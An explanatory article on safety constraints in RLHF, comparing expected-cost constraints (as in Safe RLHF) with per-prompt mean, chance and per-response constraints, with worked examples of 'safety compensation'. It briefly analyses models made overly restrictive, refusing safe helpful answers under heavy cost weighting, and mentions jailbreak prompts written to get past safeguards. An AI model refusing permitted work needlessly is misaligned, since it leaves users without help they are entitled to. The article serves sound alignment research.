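# Expected-cost and per-prompt safety constraints in language model alignment

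## What is a safety constraint in language model training, and what does it average over?

A safety constraint in language model training is a limit on how harmful a model's output may be while training makes the model more helpful. Developers usually measure harm with a second model, the cost model, which scores each response. Most methods use an expected-cost constraint, which limits the average score over all prompts and responses together. A per-prompt constraint applies the limit to each prompt separately. Both kinds build on a standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

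### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model receives a prompt x and generates a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It normally samples each token at random, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. The model is therefore a probability distribution π(y | x) over all possible responses to the prompt.

After pretraining, a language model mostly continues a prompt with the kind of text found on the internet. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, followed by unrelated web fragments. A model with further training answers in two plain sentences. RLHF is one part of that further training and has three steps.

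First, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of instructions with good responses. The result is the reference model, written π₀ here. Second, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model R(x,y) to their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the choices like this:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

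The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. If the reward model added 100 to the score of every response to a prompt, it would predict the same choices. A reward therefore has no natural zero, so it can be used to rank responses but not to judge whether any of them is good enough. This matters little when the aim is only to make responses more helpful, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to set a limit.

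In the third step the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards responses that score well. The objective is:

maximise E[R(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the trained and reference models agree, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this drift. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, as Lambert explains, and a model that optimises a proxy too hard produces poor answers that score highly.

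### Separate scores for help and harm

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. For example, a refusal is usually safe but often doesn't help the user. If annotators give one overall verdict on each pair of responses, each annotator has to decide how to weigh the two, and the reward model learns a mix of these weightings that no one deliberately chose.

The constrained version of RLHF starts with *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which separated helpfulness from harmlessness. The paper illustrates the problem with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses, and the other begins to set out what the plan would require. The second response is both more helpful and more harmful, so a single ranking cannot record both facts. Annotators first labelled each question and answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from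 hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single verdict.

The helpfulness rankings produce an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings produce the cost model C(x,y), in which a higher score means a more harmful response. Comparisons alone would leave the cost without a zero, for the same reason as with the reward, and so the safe/unsafe labels enter the fit as well. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, the loss is:

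−log σ(C(x,y₁) − C(x,y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x,y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x,y₂))

Here s is +1 for a response labeled "unsafe" and −1 for one labeled "safe". The first term puts the pair in the right order. The other two push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms by imagining a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has cost zero. Each label then amounts to one more Bradley-Terry comparison, between the real response and y₀, which never has to be written.

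On this reading, σ(C) is roughly the probability that an annotator would call the response unsafe. It is 50% at cost 0, about 95% at cost 3 and about 5% at cost −3. The cost has no lower bound, so one safe response can have a much lower cost than another.

The cost model needs the safety labels to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The conference version of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also reports a cost model fitted to the comparisons alone. That model predicted 69.5% of the preferences correctly but only 55.4% of the safety labels, and the costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. With the labels in the loss, the first-round cost model classified 95.62% of test responses correctly. Its remaining errors carry over to any constraint that uses its scores.

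### From every response to the average response

With a meaningful zero in hand, the obvious requirement is that every response to every prompt has cost zero or less. Dai and colleagues in fact wrote this down first, as their primary goal: C(x,y) ≤ 0 for all prompts x and all responses y that the model can give. They then replaced it, because guaranteeing safety for all potential responses is "not straightforward using RL methods". Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the same reason for the same step. The replacement is the expected-cost constraint:

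maximise E[R(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)
subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ b

In both lines, the prompt x comes from a set of training prompts D, and the response y comes from the model. The number b is the limit, which Dai and colleagues set to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the second and third. A limit of −3 requires the average to be some way inside the safe region.

Using an expectation is practical because it gives the cost the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same algorithm can handle both. The method comes from safe reinforcement learning, which had long used constrained Markov decision processes. In these, an agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost under a threshold. Safe RLHF applied this set-up to language models.

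Recent papers still use this formulation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the standard objective for constrained RLHF, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the same problem, including the KL penalty, before listing methods that depart from it.

### The Lagrangian and its single multiplier

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a score. They have no direct way of obeying a side condition, so the constraint has to become part of the score. The Lagrangian method does this with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

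L = E[R(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · (E[C(x,y)] − b)

Training adjusts the model to raise L and adjusts the multiplier λ to lower it. Each unit of cost subtracts λ units of reward from L. When the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so lowering L means raising λ, which penalizes harm more heavily. When the average is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

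Safe RLHF alternates between the two adjustments. One cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. The current model generates responses to a batch of prompts, two for each prompt in the published settings.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each finished response. The KL penalty applies token by token.
3. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small, moves the model towards higher reward and lower cost. The reward has weight 1/(1+λ) and the cost has weight λ/(1+λ).
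4. The new costs enter a moving average, and this average determines the next value of λ.

The weights in step 3 always sum to one. At λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 4 the cost has four fifths of the weight. The rule in step 4 is:

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α · λₖ · (Ĉ − b)

Here Ĉ is the moving average of the cost and α is a step size. The logarithm keeps λ positive. If λ is 1, α is 0.01 (the value in the first round) and the average cost is 2 points above the limit, the rule multiplies λ by e^0.02, an increase of about 2%. Changes of this size add up over a few hundred steps. The moving average smooths out the noise of single batches, which would otherwise make λ fluctuate sharply.

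In step 3, the cost of each response affects the model's update, which pushes the model away from harmful responses. The multiplier λ depends on these costs only through Ĉ, and the same λ applies to every prompt.

A formula makes the consequence visible. For a fixed λ, Du and colleagues show that the model which maximises L satisfies:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((R(x,y) − λ · C(x,y))/β)

The ideal behaviour on a prompt depends on the rewards and costs of that prompt's own responses, on the reference model, and on λ. No other prompt appears in the formula. In plain RLHF, where λ is zero, the mix of training prompts has no influence on the ideal solution at all. With an expected-cost constraint the mix does matter, and λ is the only channel through which it can. Add many prompts with very low costs to the training set, and the average falls, λ falls with it, and the ideal model becomes more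 willing to accept cost on every prompt, including those that were there before. (A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so in practice they influence one another in other ways too.)

A developer could instead drop the constraint and set a fixed weight on the cost by hand. Dai and colleagues tried seven such weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adaptive multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ has the same optimum, so the adaptive multiplier's advantage presumably comes from the path training takes or from gaps between the weights they tried. The constraint does provide a way to choose the weight, since the developer sets a limit on cost and training finds the weight that meets it.

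Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, starting from the small model Alpaca-7B, Dai and colleagues cut the share of responses that human annotators flagged as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also judged the final model more helpful. The later rounds added fresh annotations and new prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

### Two random draws and one number

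The expected cost E[C(x,y)] averages over two draws at once. The first draw decides which prompt arrives. The second decides which response the model gives to it. Taking them in order:

E[C(x,y)] = E over prompts of m(x), where m(x) = E over responses of C(x,y)

The inner quantity m(x) is the mean cost for a single prompt. The constraint limits the average of these means but does not limit any one of them.

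Developers control the first draw because they assemble the prompt set. Dai and colleagues report that the set had 5,318 prompts in the first round of Safe RLHF, of which 1,448 (about 27%) were unrelated to safety. By the third round the set had grown to 5,550 prompts, and the largest group was 2,471 safety-related prompts that the researchers classed as already solved. "Average cost" in these experiments means the average over this mixture. A different mixture would give the same model a different average, and real users may send a different mixture from the one used in training.

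The second draw is from the model, so its distribution changes during training and also depends on the sampling settings. Dai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2 during training, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent than they would be under the model's own probabilities. To plot reward against cost on their evaluation prompts, they used greedy search, which always takes the most likely token and so gives one fixed response per prompt. Those plots therefore show how cost varies from prompt to prompt, but not how it varies among the possible responses to one prompt.

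In practice, the expected cost has to be estimated from samples. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* samples N prompts and then J responses to each, which gives a table of costs with N rows and J columns. The estimate is the mean of all N × J entries. Shuffling the entries among the rows, so that each cost belongs to a different prompt, would not change this mean, so it would not affect whether the model meets the limit or which way the multiplier moves next. Very low costs on one prompt can therefore offset high costs on another, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) named safety compensation.

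## How can a model meet the average limit and still be unsafe on some prompts?

Peng and colleagues illustrate safety compensation with two prompts. A model's response to prompt A has a cost of −10, and its response to prompt B has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its response to prompt B is unsafe.

In the average, a five-point drop in cost on one prompt cancels a five-point rise on another, even if the rise adds far more risk than the drop removes. The probability that an annotator would call a response unsafe is roughly σ(C), where C is the cost. A drop from −5 to −10 therefore lowers this probability only from 0.7% to almost zero, while a rise from 0 to +5 increases it from 50% to about 99%.

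A stricter limit makes it harder for low costs to offset high ones but doesn't prevent it. Under the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, costs of −10 and +5 would fail, but costs of −11 and +5 would pass. Prompts unrelated to safety, about 27% of the first-round set in Safe RLHF, can also supply the negative costs. If responses to these prompts had an average cost of −5, responses to the rest could average almost +1.9 and still meet a limit of zero. At that cost, annotators would call a response unsafe about 87% of the time.

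An early version of the paper by Peng and colleagues gives two real responses from the model that the first round of Safe RLHF produced. When a user asks for good reasons to kill a person, the model answers that there are none and describes the harm that killing does to friends and family. When another user asks why you should try to get lots of YouTube views by filming a prank in which you snatch a police officer's gun and replace it with a breadstick, the model doesn't mention that such a video is harmful or that the prank may be illegal. These responses show that the model's safety is uneven, but they can't show that the careful answer about killing made the prank answer worse. To establish that, we need to look at how the average enters training.

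### Why training stops reducing the harm

In the two-prompt example, the average is 2.5 points below the limit, so the multiplier λ falls. With the first-round settings of Safe RLHF, λ starts at 1 and each step at first lowers it by about 2.5%. If the average stayed at −2.5, λ would reach 0.5 after about 40 steps and 0.25 after about 120. The cost's share of the total weight would fall from a half to a third, then to a fifth.

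Training still penalizes the unsafe response to prompt B, but less and less as λ falls, until the response's higher reward outweighs the penalty. Suppose this response has reward 4 and cost +5, and a safe alternative has reward 1 and cost −5. Their combined scores, R − λC, are 4 − 5λ and 1 + 5λ, so the unsafe response scores higher once λ drops below 0.3. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the ideal model also becomes more likely to give the unsafe response than the safe one below exactly this value.

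*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the best value of λ. If the model that ignores cost already meets the limit, the best λ is zero and the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, the ideal model's average cost exactly equals the limit. This is because lowering λ can never lower the ideal model's average cost. While that cost is below the limit, λ can fall further, and the model can become more helpful but also more harmful.

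An average of −2.5 is therefore stable only if λ is zero. Otherwise, training continues until the average rises back to zero. The response to prompt B could reach a cost of +10 before the two-prompt average exceeded the limit.

In Dai and colleagues' training log, the multiplier λ is smaller when the model meets the constraint. They present this as an advantage, arguing that it avoids over-optimising for harmlessness, which would make the model less helpful. This is reasonable if the model is safe on all prompts, but λ falls in the same way when a few very negative costs lower the average, even if the model is unsafe on other prompts.

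In practice, λ may not get near zero. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, they kept λ between 1 and 80, so the cost always had at least as much weight as the reward. This minimum keeps some pressure on unsafe responses, but it puts the same pressure on responses that are already safe. Lowering a safe response's cost from −5 to −10 counts as much as lowering an unsafe one's from +5 to 0. Training can therefore make some responses overly restrictive while leaving others unsafe, as Peng and colleagues describe.

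### What an average limit does rule out

An average limit does exclude some outcomes. How much it excludes depends on whether costs can be negative.

Take costs that are never negative first. Every response with a cost of at least τ contributes at least τ to the total, and no other response can subtract anything. This gives Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ τ) ≤ E[C]/τ

If the average cost is at most 1, for example, then at most 20% of responses can have a cost of 5 or more. This guarantee is loose, but the average limit alone cannot give a tighter one. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this as the starting point for a method that limits how often failures occur. Its Proposition 2.1 states that for any average limit μ, larger threshold τ and failure rate α with ατ < μ, there is a non-negative quantity Z that has a mean of at most μ and still exceeds τ with probability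 at least α.

The proof constructs a quantity Z that is slightly more than τ with probability α and zero otherwise. Its mean is slightly more than ατ, which is still below μ. With μ = 1 and τ = 5, Z could be 5.2 in 19% of cases and 0 in the rest, for a mean of 0.988. The failure rate can therefore be arbitrarily close to the 20% bound from Markov's inequality.

Entesari and Fazlyab study a measure of harm other than the learned cost. Here Z is the damage that further training does to a model's behaviour on a safety example. In their experiments, they measure this damage by how much less likely the model becomes to give an approved safe answer. The measure is negative when training makes the safe answer more likely. When it is averaged, improvements on some examples can therefore also cancel out damage on others. The proposition doesn't cover this cancellation because it assumes that Z is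 non-negative.

The costs in Safe RLHF are signed, and for them Markov's inequality fails as it stands. It can be rescued if no cost is lower than some floor −B. Add B to every cost. The shifted costs are never negative, and if the original average is at most zero, the shifted average is at most B. Markov's inequality then gives:

P(C ≥ τ) = P(C + B ≥ τ + B) ≤ B/(B + τ)

With a floor of −10 and a threshold of 5, the bound is 10/15, or two thirds. Three responses with costs of +5, +5 and −10 reach it exactly, since their average cost is zero and two of the three are unsafe. If the average limit is b instead of zero, the bound is (B + b)/(B + τ). The table gives the largest share of responses that can reach each threshold.

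| Lowest possible cost | Threshold τ | Average limit 0 | Average limit −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 67% | 47% |
| −10 | 1 | 91% | 64% |
| −20 | 5 | 80% | 68% |
| −20 | 1 | 95% | 81% |

The bound is weaker when the cost floor is lower, and weaker for mildly unsafe responses than for severe ones. As τ approaches zero, B/(B + τ) approaches 100%, so an average limit of zero puts no useful cap on the share of responses that are unsafe at all. The same bound applies to prompts. If every prompt's mean cost m(x) is at least −10 and these means average zero, up to two thirds of prompts can have a mean cost of 5 or more.

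It isn't obvious what the floor should be. Du and colleagues assume in their analysis that all costs lie between fixed bounds, and so does *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. But the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained ends in an ordinary linear layer, which can output any number. They included a penalty on large squared costs in the loss, but set its strength to zero in the first round and to 0.01 afterwards. Without a floor, the guarantee no longer holds. In principle, 99% of responses could have a cost of +5 and the average would still be zero if the remaining 1% had a cost of −495.

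These are worst cases that the constraint permits, though training may not produce them. Whether they matter depends partly on who chooses the prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) stresses jailbreak prompts, which people write to get past a model's safeguards. These people don't sample prompts at random from the training set, so even a small share of unsafe prompts may be enough for them. The paper also points out that the Lagrangian method guarantees the limit only on average over training steps, so the model at any one step, including the last, may exceed it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) considers the expected-cost constraint often inadequate where tail risk, the risk of rare but very high costs, matters.

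### Training runs that start above, near and below the limit

Peng and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, the model Dai and colleagues had started from, on three sets of training prompts. They chose the sets so that the average cost of the model's responses was above the limit of zero on one, close to zero on another, and below zero on the third. Without any safety training, the same model was "safe on average" or "unsafe on average" depending only on which prompts were included in the average.

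On the set with an average cost below zero, the model already met the expected-cost constraint, yet nearly half of its responses were unsafe. The safe responses had costs far enough below zero to outweigh the unsafe ones. The constraint would not make training reduce those unsafe responses, since λ begins to fall from the first step.

The researchers then trained the model on each set with Safe RLHF and with their own method, RePO, which gives safe responses no credit for negative costs. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds and counted the unsafe responses, those with a cost above zero, in each batch of 128. In the last steps of training, about a third of each batch was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few responses under RePO.

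The early version of the paper reports another Safe RLHF experiment, also with five seeds, in which the number of unsafe responses rose during training. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the mechanism described above, saying that the average was already under the limit, so training favoured helpfulness and made some responses less safe.

These runs are good evidence that compensation happens in real training, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap between the two methods it explains. RePO's multiplier can only rise during training, while Safe RLHF's can fall, so RePO may have put more weight on safety overall. Some of its advantage could come from that extra weight rather than from how it treats negative costs. A Safe RLHF run with a lower limit, tuned to put the same overall weight on safety as RePO, would help separate the two explanations.

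The limit in these runs was also zero. Dai and colleagues reached a low rate of harm in their later rounds, which used a stricter limit and fresh data. A model trained under an average limit can therefore have a low rate of harm, even though the limit doesn't enforce it.

The cost model that guided training was also used to label responses as unsafe, so its mistakes affect both the training and the counts. If the runs used the high sampling temperature that Peng and colleagues list for training Alpaca-7B with RePO, the counts also come from batches with more unlikely responses than usual.

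### Compensation between prompts and within one prompt

In the example with costs of −10 and +5, each prompt has a single response. Negative costs can also offset positive ones among the different responses to one prompt. Consider two models that each give two equally likely responses to prompts A and B:

| | Costs on prompt A | Costs on prompt B | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | −10, −10 | +5, +5 | −10 | +5 |
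| Erratic model | −10, +5 | −10, +5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Both models have an average cost of −2.5, and half of each model's responses are unsafe. The uneven model always responds safely to prompt A and unsafely to prompt B. The erratic model's safety varies at random, so a user who gets a refusal can try again and may get an unsafe response.

The difference matters for choosing a remedy. A limit of zero on each prompt's mean cost would rule out the uneven model, whose mean on prompt B is +5, but not the erratic model, whose mean is below zero on both prompts. Counting the unsafe responses in a batch can't distinguish the two models. That requires sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing the spread of costs within prompts with the spread between them.

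Real models can give both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompt. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B as their starting point partly because it does this. Newer models are more consistent, but not fully so. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test in which Llama 3.1 8B answered 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. Another language model classified 83.1% of the responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial compliance and 5.9% as full compliance. For 32% of the prompts, the classification varied across the 20 responses.

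Many of these changes were occasional. On 17.7% of prompts, a strong majority of responses still received the same verdict, while 14.3% of prompts were substantially unstable. The choice of judge also made some difference. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, 27.3% of prompts had a change. The experiment didn't vary how the model was trained, so it can't show that an average constraint causes the inconsistency. But it does show that prompts with both safe and unsafe responses are common enough for compensation within prompts to matter.

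The two forms of compensation also respond differently when λ rises. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives how fast the ideal model's average cost falls as λ increases. The rate is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β, the strength of the KL penalty. The same calculation works for a single prompt:

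rate at which m(x) falls = (variance of C(x,y) over responses y to x)/β

If half the responses to a prompt have cost −10 and half have cost +5, the variance of the cost is about 56. If only one response in a hundred has cost −10 and the rest have cost +5, the variance is about 2.2. A small increase in λ lowers the mean cost about 25 times less for the second prompt than for the first, even though the second is much more dangerous. If every response has the same cost, the variance is zero and a small increase in λ has no effect.

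When the average is over the limit and λ goes up, most of the early improvement comes from prompts that already get a mix of safe and unsafe responses. This may bring the average under the limit before the model improves much on prompts it consistently answers unsafely. Sampling adds to the problem because training may not see the rare safe responses to those prompts. With two responses per prompt, as in Safe RLHF, a prompt that gets a safe response 1% of the time yields two unsafe ones about 98% of the time, and training then has no safe response to reinforce.

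## What can it mean to require safety on every prompt?

A limit on each prompt's mean cost still allows the erratic model, which answers every prompt unsafely half the time, so "safe on every prompt" needs a more precise definition. A constraint can limit the mean cost or the probability of an unsafe response, and it can do so over all prompts together or for each prompt separately. These choices give four constraints, and a fifth allows no unsafe responses.

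### Five constraints

As before, m(x) is the mean cost of the model's responses to prompt x. Let p(x) be the probability that a response to x is unsafe, meaning that its cost is above zero, and let α be a small probability such as 1%. With a cost limit of zero, the constraints are:

| | Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | Expected-cost | E[m(x)] ≤ 0 | The mean cost over all prompts and responses is zero or less |
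| (2) | Per-prompt mean | m(x) ≤ 0 for every x | The mean cost is zero or less on each prompt |
| (3) | Overall chance | E[p(x)] ≤ α | At most a share α of all responses is unsafe |
| (4) | Per-prompt chance | p(x) ≤ α for every x | On each prompt, the probability of an unsafe response is at most α |
| (5) | Per-response | p(x) = 0 for every x | The model never gives an unsafe response |

"Every x" means every prompt in the training set. Safe RLHF uses the expected-cost constraint. Peng and colleagues call the per-response constraint "critical safety".

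The two chance constraints are mean constraints on a simpler cost. If every unsafe response has a cost of 1 and every safe response has a cost of 0, the mean cost on a prompt is p(x). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this substitution to turn a limit on visits to unsafe states into an expected-cost limit. The simpler cost does not measure how safe or unsafe a response is, so a response with an original cost of +0.1 counts as much as one with +10, and a barely safe response counts the same as a very safe one.

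### Which constraints imply which

If no response has a positive cost, no prompt has a positive mean cost, and then neither does the whole set. The same reasoning works for probabilities, as long as α stays the same. This gives two chains:

(5) ⇒ (2) ⇒ (1)
(5) ⇒ (4) ⇒ (3)

None of these arrows can be reversed, and no arrow connects (1) or (2) with (3) or (4). Limiting the mean doesn't limit how often failures happen, so the erratic model meets the per-prompt mean constraint but fails both chance constraints for any α below 50%. Chance constraints, in turn, don't limit how bad failures are. Suppose a model's response to any prompt has a cost of −0.01 with 99% probability and +5 with 1% probability. The model meets the per-prompt chance constraint at 1%, but its mean cost is about +0.04 on every prompt, so it fails even the expected-cost constraint.

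An overall chance constraint limits how many prompts can have a high risk. If 1% of all responses are unsafe, Markov's inequality implies that at most 10% of prompts can have a risk of 10% or more, and at most 1% can always get an unsafe response. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% on each of the 5,318 prompts in the first round of Safe RLHF would require an overall limit of about two in a million, if all prompts are equally likely.

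A carefully chosen expected-cost constraint can also imply a chance constraint. If the cost is never negative and is at least 1 for every unsafe response, a mean cost of at most α ensures that at most a share α of responses is unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about robots and adds that the two constraints are not equivalent. The expected-cost constraint may exclude models that meet the chance constraint, which is why Wachi and colleagues call replacing the chance constraint this way a conservative approximation.

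Their survey assumes that costs are never negative and notes that its theoretical results depend on this. The average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so under this assumption (1), (2) and (5) would be the same constraint at a limit of zero. RePO relies on this fact when it removes the negative part of the cost.

### The ideal model under each constraint

The training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. Its exact solution is easiest to see for a single prompt. Take any score S(y) for the responses and define:

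π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(S(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(S(y)/β)

The sum runs over all possible responses. Writing out the KL divergence between π and π\* and rearranging gives, for every model π:

E[S(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so π\* is the ideal model and β · log Z is the highest value the objective can reach. Each constraint changes only the score:

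1. **Expected-cost:** π ∝ π₀ · exp((R − λC)/β), with one λ for all prompts. This is the formula that Du and colleagues derive.
2. **Per-prompt mean:** π ∝ π₀ · exp((R − λ(x)C)/β), with a separate λ(x) for each prompt.
3. **Overall chance:** π ∝ π₀ · exp(R/β), with the weight of every unsafe response multiplied by exp(−λ/β).
4. **Per-prompt chance:** the same formula as for the overall chance constraint, with λ(x) in place of λ.
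5. **Per-response:** π ∝ π₀ · exp(R/β) for safe responses, and zero for unsafe ones.

A per-prompt constraint splits the problem into a separate one for each prompt, so the multiplier λ becomes λ(x). Low costs on one prompt can't offset high costs on another, and each λ(x) only has to be large enough to meet the limit on its own prompt. λ(x) is zero for any prompt where the model trained on reward alone would already meet the limit.

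The mean constraints also change the relative odds of safe responses. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, they multiply the odds of a response with cost −10 relative to one with cost −1 by e^4.5, or about 90. The chance constraints and the per-response constraint leave the relative odds of safe responses unchanged.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, derive the last formula for the case without rewards. They look for the model closest to the original, in KL divergence, whose texts all satisfy a yes/no condition, such as being about sports. The solution is the original model restricted to texts that satisfy the condition, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. The formula doesn't give a practical way to sample from this model, so they train another language model to approximate it.

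Suppose all safe responses to a prompt have the same reward, and the reference model answers safely with probability s. The restricted model multiplies the probability of each safe response by 1/s, so its KL divergence from the reference model is −log s. This is 0.69 if the reference model is safe half the time, 4.6 if it is safe 1% of the time, and 13.8 if it is safe once in a million responses.

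### Two prompts under all five constraints

Suppose two prompts, A and B, are equally likely and β = 1. On prompt A, every response has cost −10. On prompt B, the model can comply, with reward 4 and cost +5, or refuse, with reward 0 and cost −5. The reference model chooses each option on prompt B with probability 1/2.

Only the probability of complying on B matters for safety. Under a mean constraint, the formulas give e^(4 − 10λ) to 1 odds of complying, since complying scores 4 − 5λ and refusing scores 5λ. Under a chance constraint, the odds are e^(4 − λ) to 1. The table shows the results for B.

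| Constraint | Multiplier | Probability of complying | Mean cost | Mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Expected-cost | 0 | 0.98 | +4.8 | 3.9 | 0.60 |
| (2) Per-prompt mean | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| (3) Overall chance, 5% | 6.2 | 0.10 | −4.0 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| (4) Per-prompt chance, 1% | 8.6 | 0.01 | −4.9 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| (5) Per-response | infinite | 0 | −5.0 | 0 | 0.69 |

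The expected-cost constraint has no effect, because even if the model always complied on B, the average cost over both prompts would be −2.5. The per-prompt mean constraint stops A from offsetting B, but refusals on B can still offset compliance on B, so half of the responses to B are unsafe. A stricter limit of −3 on each prompt's mean would reduce the unsafe share to 20%.

With an overall chance limit of 5%, all of the allowed risk falls on B and none on A, so the risk on B is 10%. A per-prompt limit of 5% would hold it to 5%. The table uses 1% for the per-prompt constraint, so rows (3) and (4) differ because of both the smaller α and the separate limits.

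On B, the training objective (mean reward minus KL divergence) falls from 3.33 under the expected-cost constraint to 2.00, 0.03, −0.60 and −0.69 under the other four. The last step, from a 1% risk to none, lowers the objective by only about 0.1.

There is a general formula for the whole loss. Removing the unsafe responses from the sum Z leaves a fraction of it, and this fraction is the probability that the unconstrained ideal model answers safely. The per-response constraint therefore lowers the objective on a prompt by:

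−β · log(probability that the unconstrained ideal model answers safely)

On B this probability is 1.8%, so the loss is 4.02. On a prompt where the unconstrained model is already safe 99% of the time, the loss is 0.01. In theory, banning unsafe responses causes very little loss on most ordinary prompts and a large loss on prompts where the most helpful response is harmful.

A very large λ in the expected-cost formula would not achieve the same thing, because a large weight on a signed cost makes the lowest-cost response the most likely, even when a more helpful response is also safe. Suppose the model can also give a partial answer to B, with reward 3 and cost −1, and the reference model gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Under the per-response constraint, the ideal model gives the partial answer 95% of the time and refuses the other 5%. With λ = 2 on the signed cost, compliance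 falls to about one in nine million, but the model now refuses more than 99% of the time because a refusal has a lower cost than the partial answer.

### When no model can meet the constraint

A constraint is feasible if at least one model can meet it. The expected-cost constraint is usually feasible, because easy prompts can offset prompts that have no safe response. The per-prompt constraints are feasible only if every prompt has at least one safe response.

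In robotics, there may be no safe action. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give the example of a car that is already too fast and too close to an obstacle to stop in time. A language model can usually refuse. In their theory of the per-response constraint, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, assume that the reference model gives some safe response to every prompt with at least a fixed probability δ, and suggest "I cannot answer that" as an example. A model that always gave this response would satisfy the constraint with a finite KL divergence from the reference model, at most log(1/δ).

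"Safe" here means safe according to the cost model. If the cost model gives every response to even one prompt a positive cost, wrongly including refusals, no language model can meet the per-prompt constraint there, and the whole problem is infeasible. This is a practical concern because the first-round cost model in Safe RLHF misclassified about 4% of test responses.

Training alone can't make a language model strictly meet the per-response constraint if even one text up to the maximum length would be an unsafe response to the prompt. The model calculates the probability of each next token with the softmax function, which turns any finite scores into probabilities above zero, so every such text has some probability. Developers can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero by blocking tokens or filtering responses, but training only makes unsafe texts less likely. In practice, a trained model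 can at best meet the per-prompt chance constraint with a very small α.

### Why finite multipliers may not be enough

Methods that train with multipliers depend on a result called strong duality. For a given multiplier λ, let g(λ) be the highest value any model can reach on the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus the constraint weighted by λ. The constraint term doesn't lower the score of a model that meets the constraint, so every g(λ) is an upper bound on the best value possible under the constraint. Strong duality holds when the lowest of these bounds equals that best value, so that searching for the right multiplier also solves the original problem.

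A common way to guarantee this is Slater's condition, which requires some model to meet the constraint with room to spare. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* assumes this condition for the expected-cost constraint. The condition is sufficient there because the objective is concave in the model's probabilities and the expected cost is linear in them.

The room to spare also limits how large the best multiplier can be. If some model reaches a value v on the objective and beats the limit by a margin s, then:

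λ ≤ (constrained optimum − v)/s

On prompt B, always refusing has a value of −0.69 and meets the per-prompt mean limit with a margin of 5. The constrained optimum is 2.0, so the multiplier λ(B) can be at most (2.0 + 0.69)/5 = 0.54. Its actual value is 0.4. Under a per-prompt chance limit of α = 1%, always refusing leaves a margin of only 0.01, so the multiplier can be as large as 9.6, and its actual value is 8.6. As α approaches zero, the margin disappears and the multiplier grows without bound.

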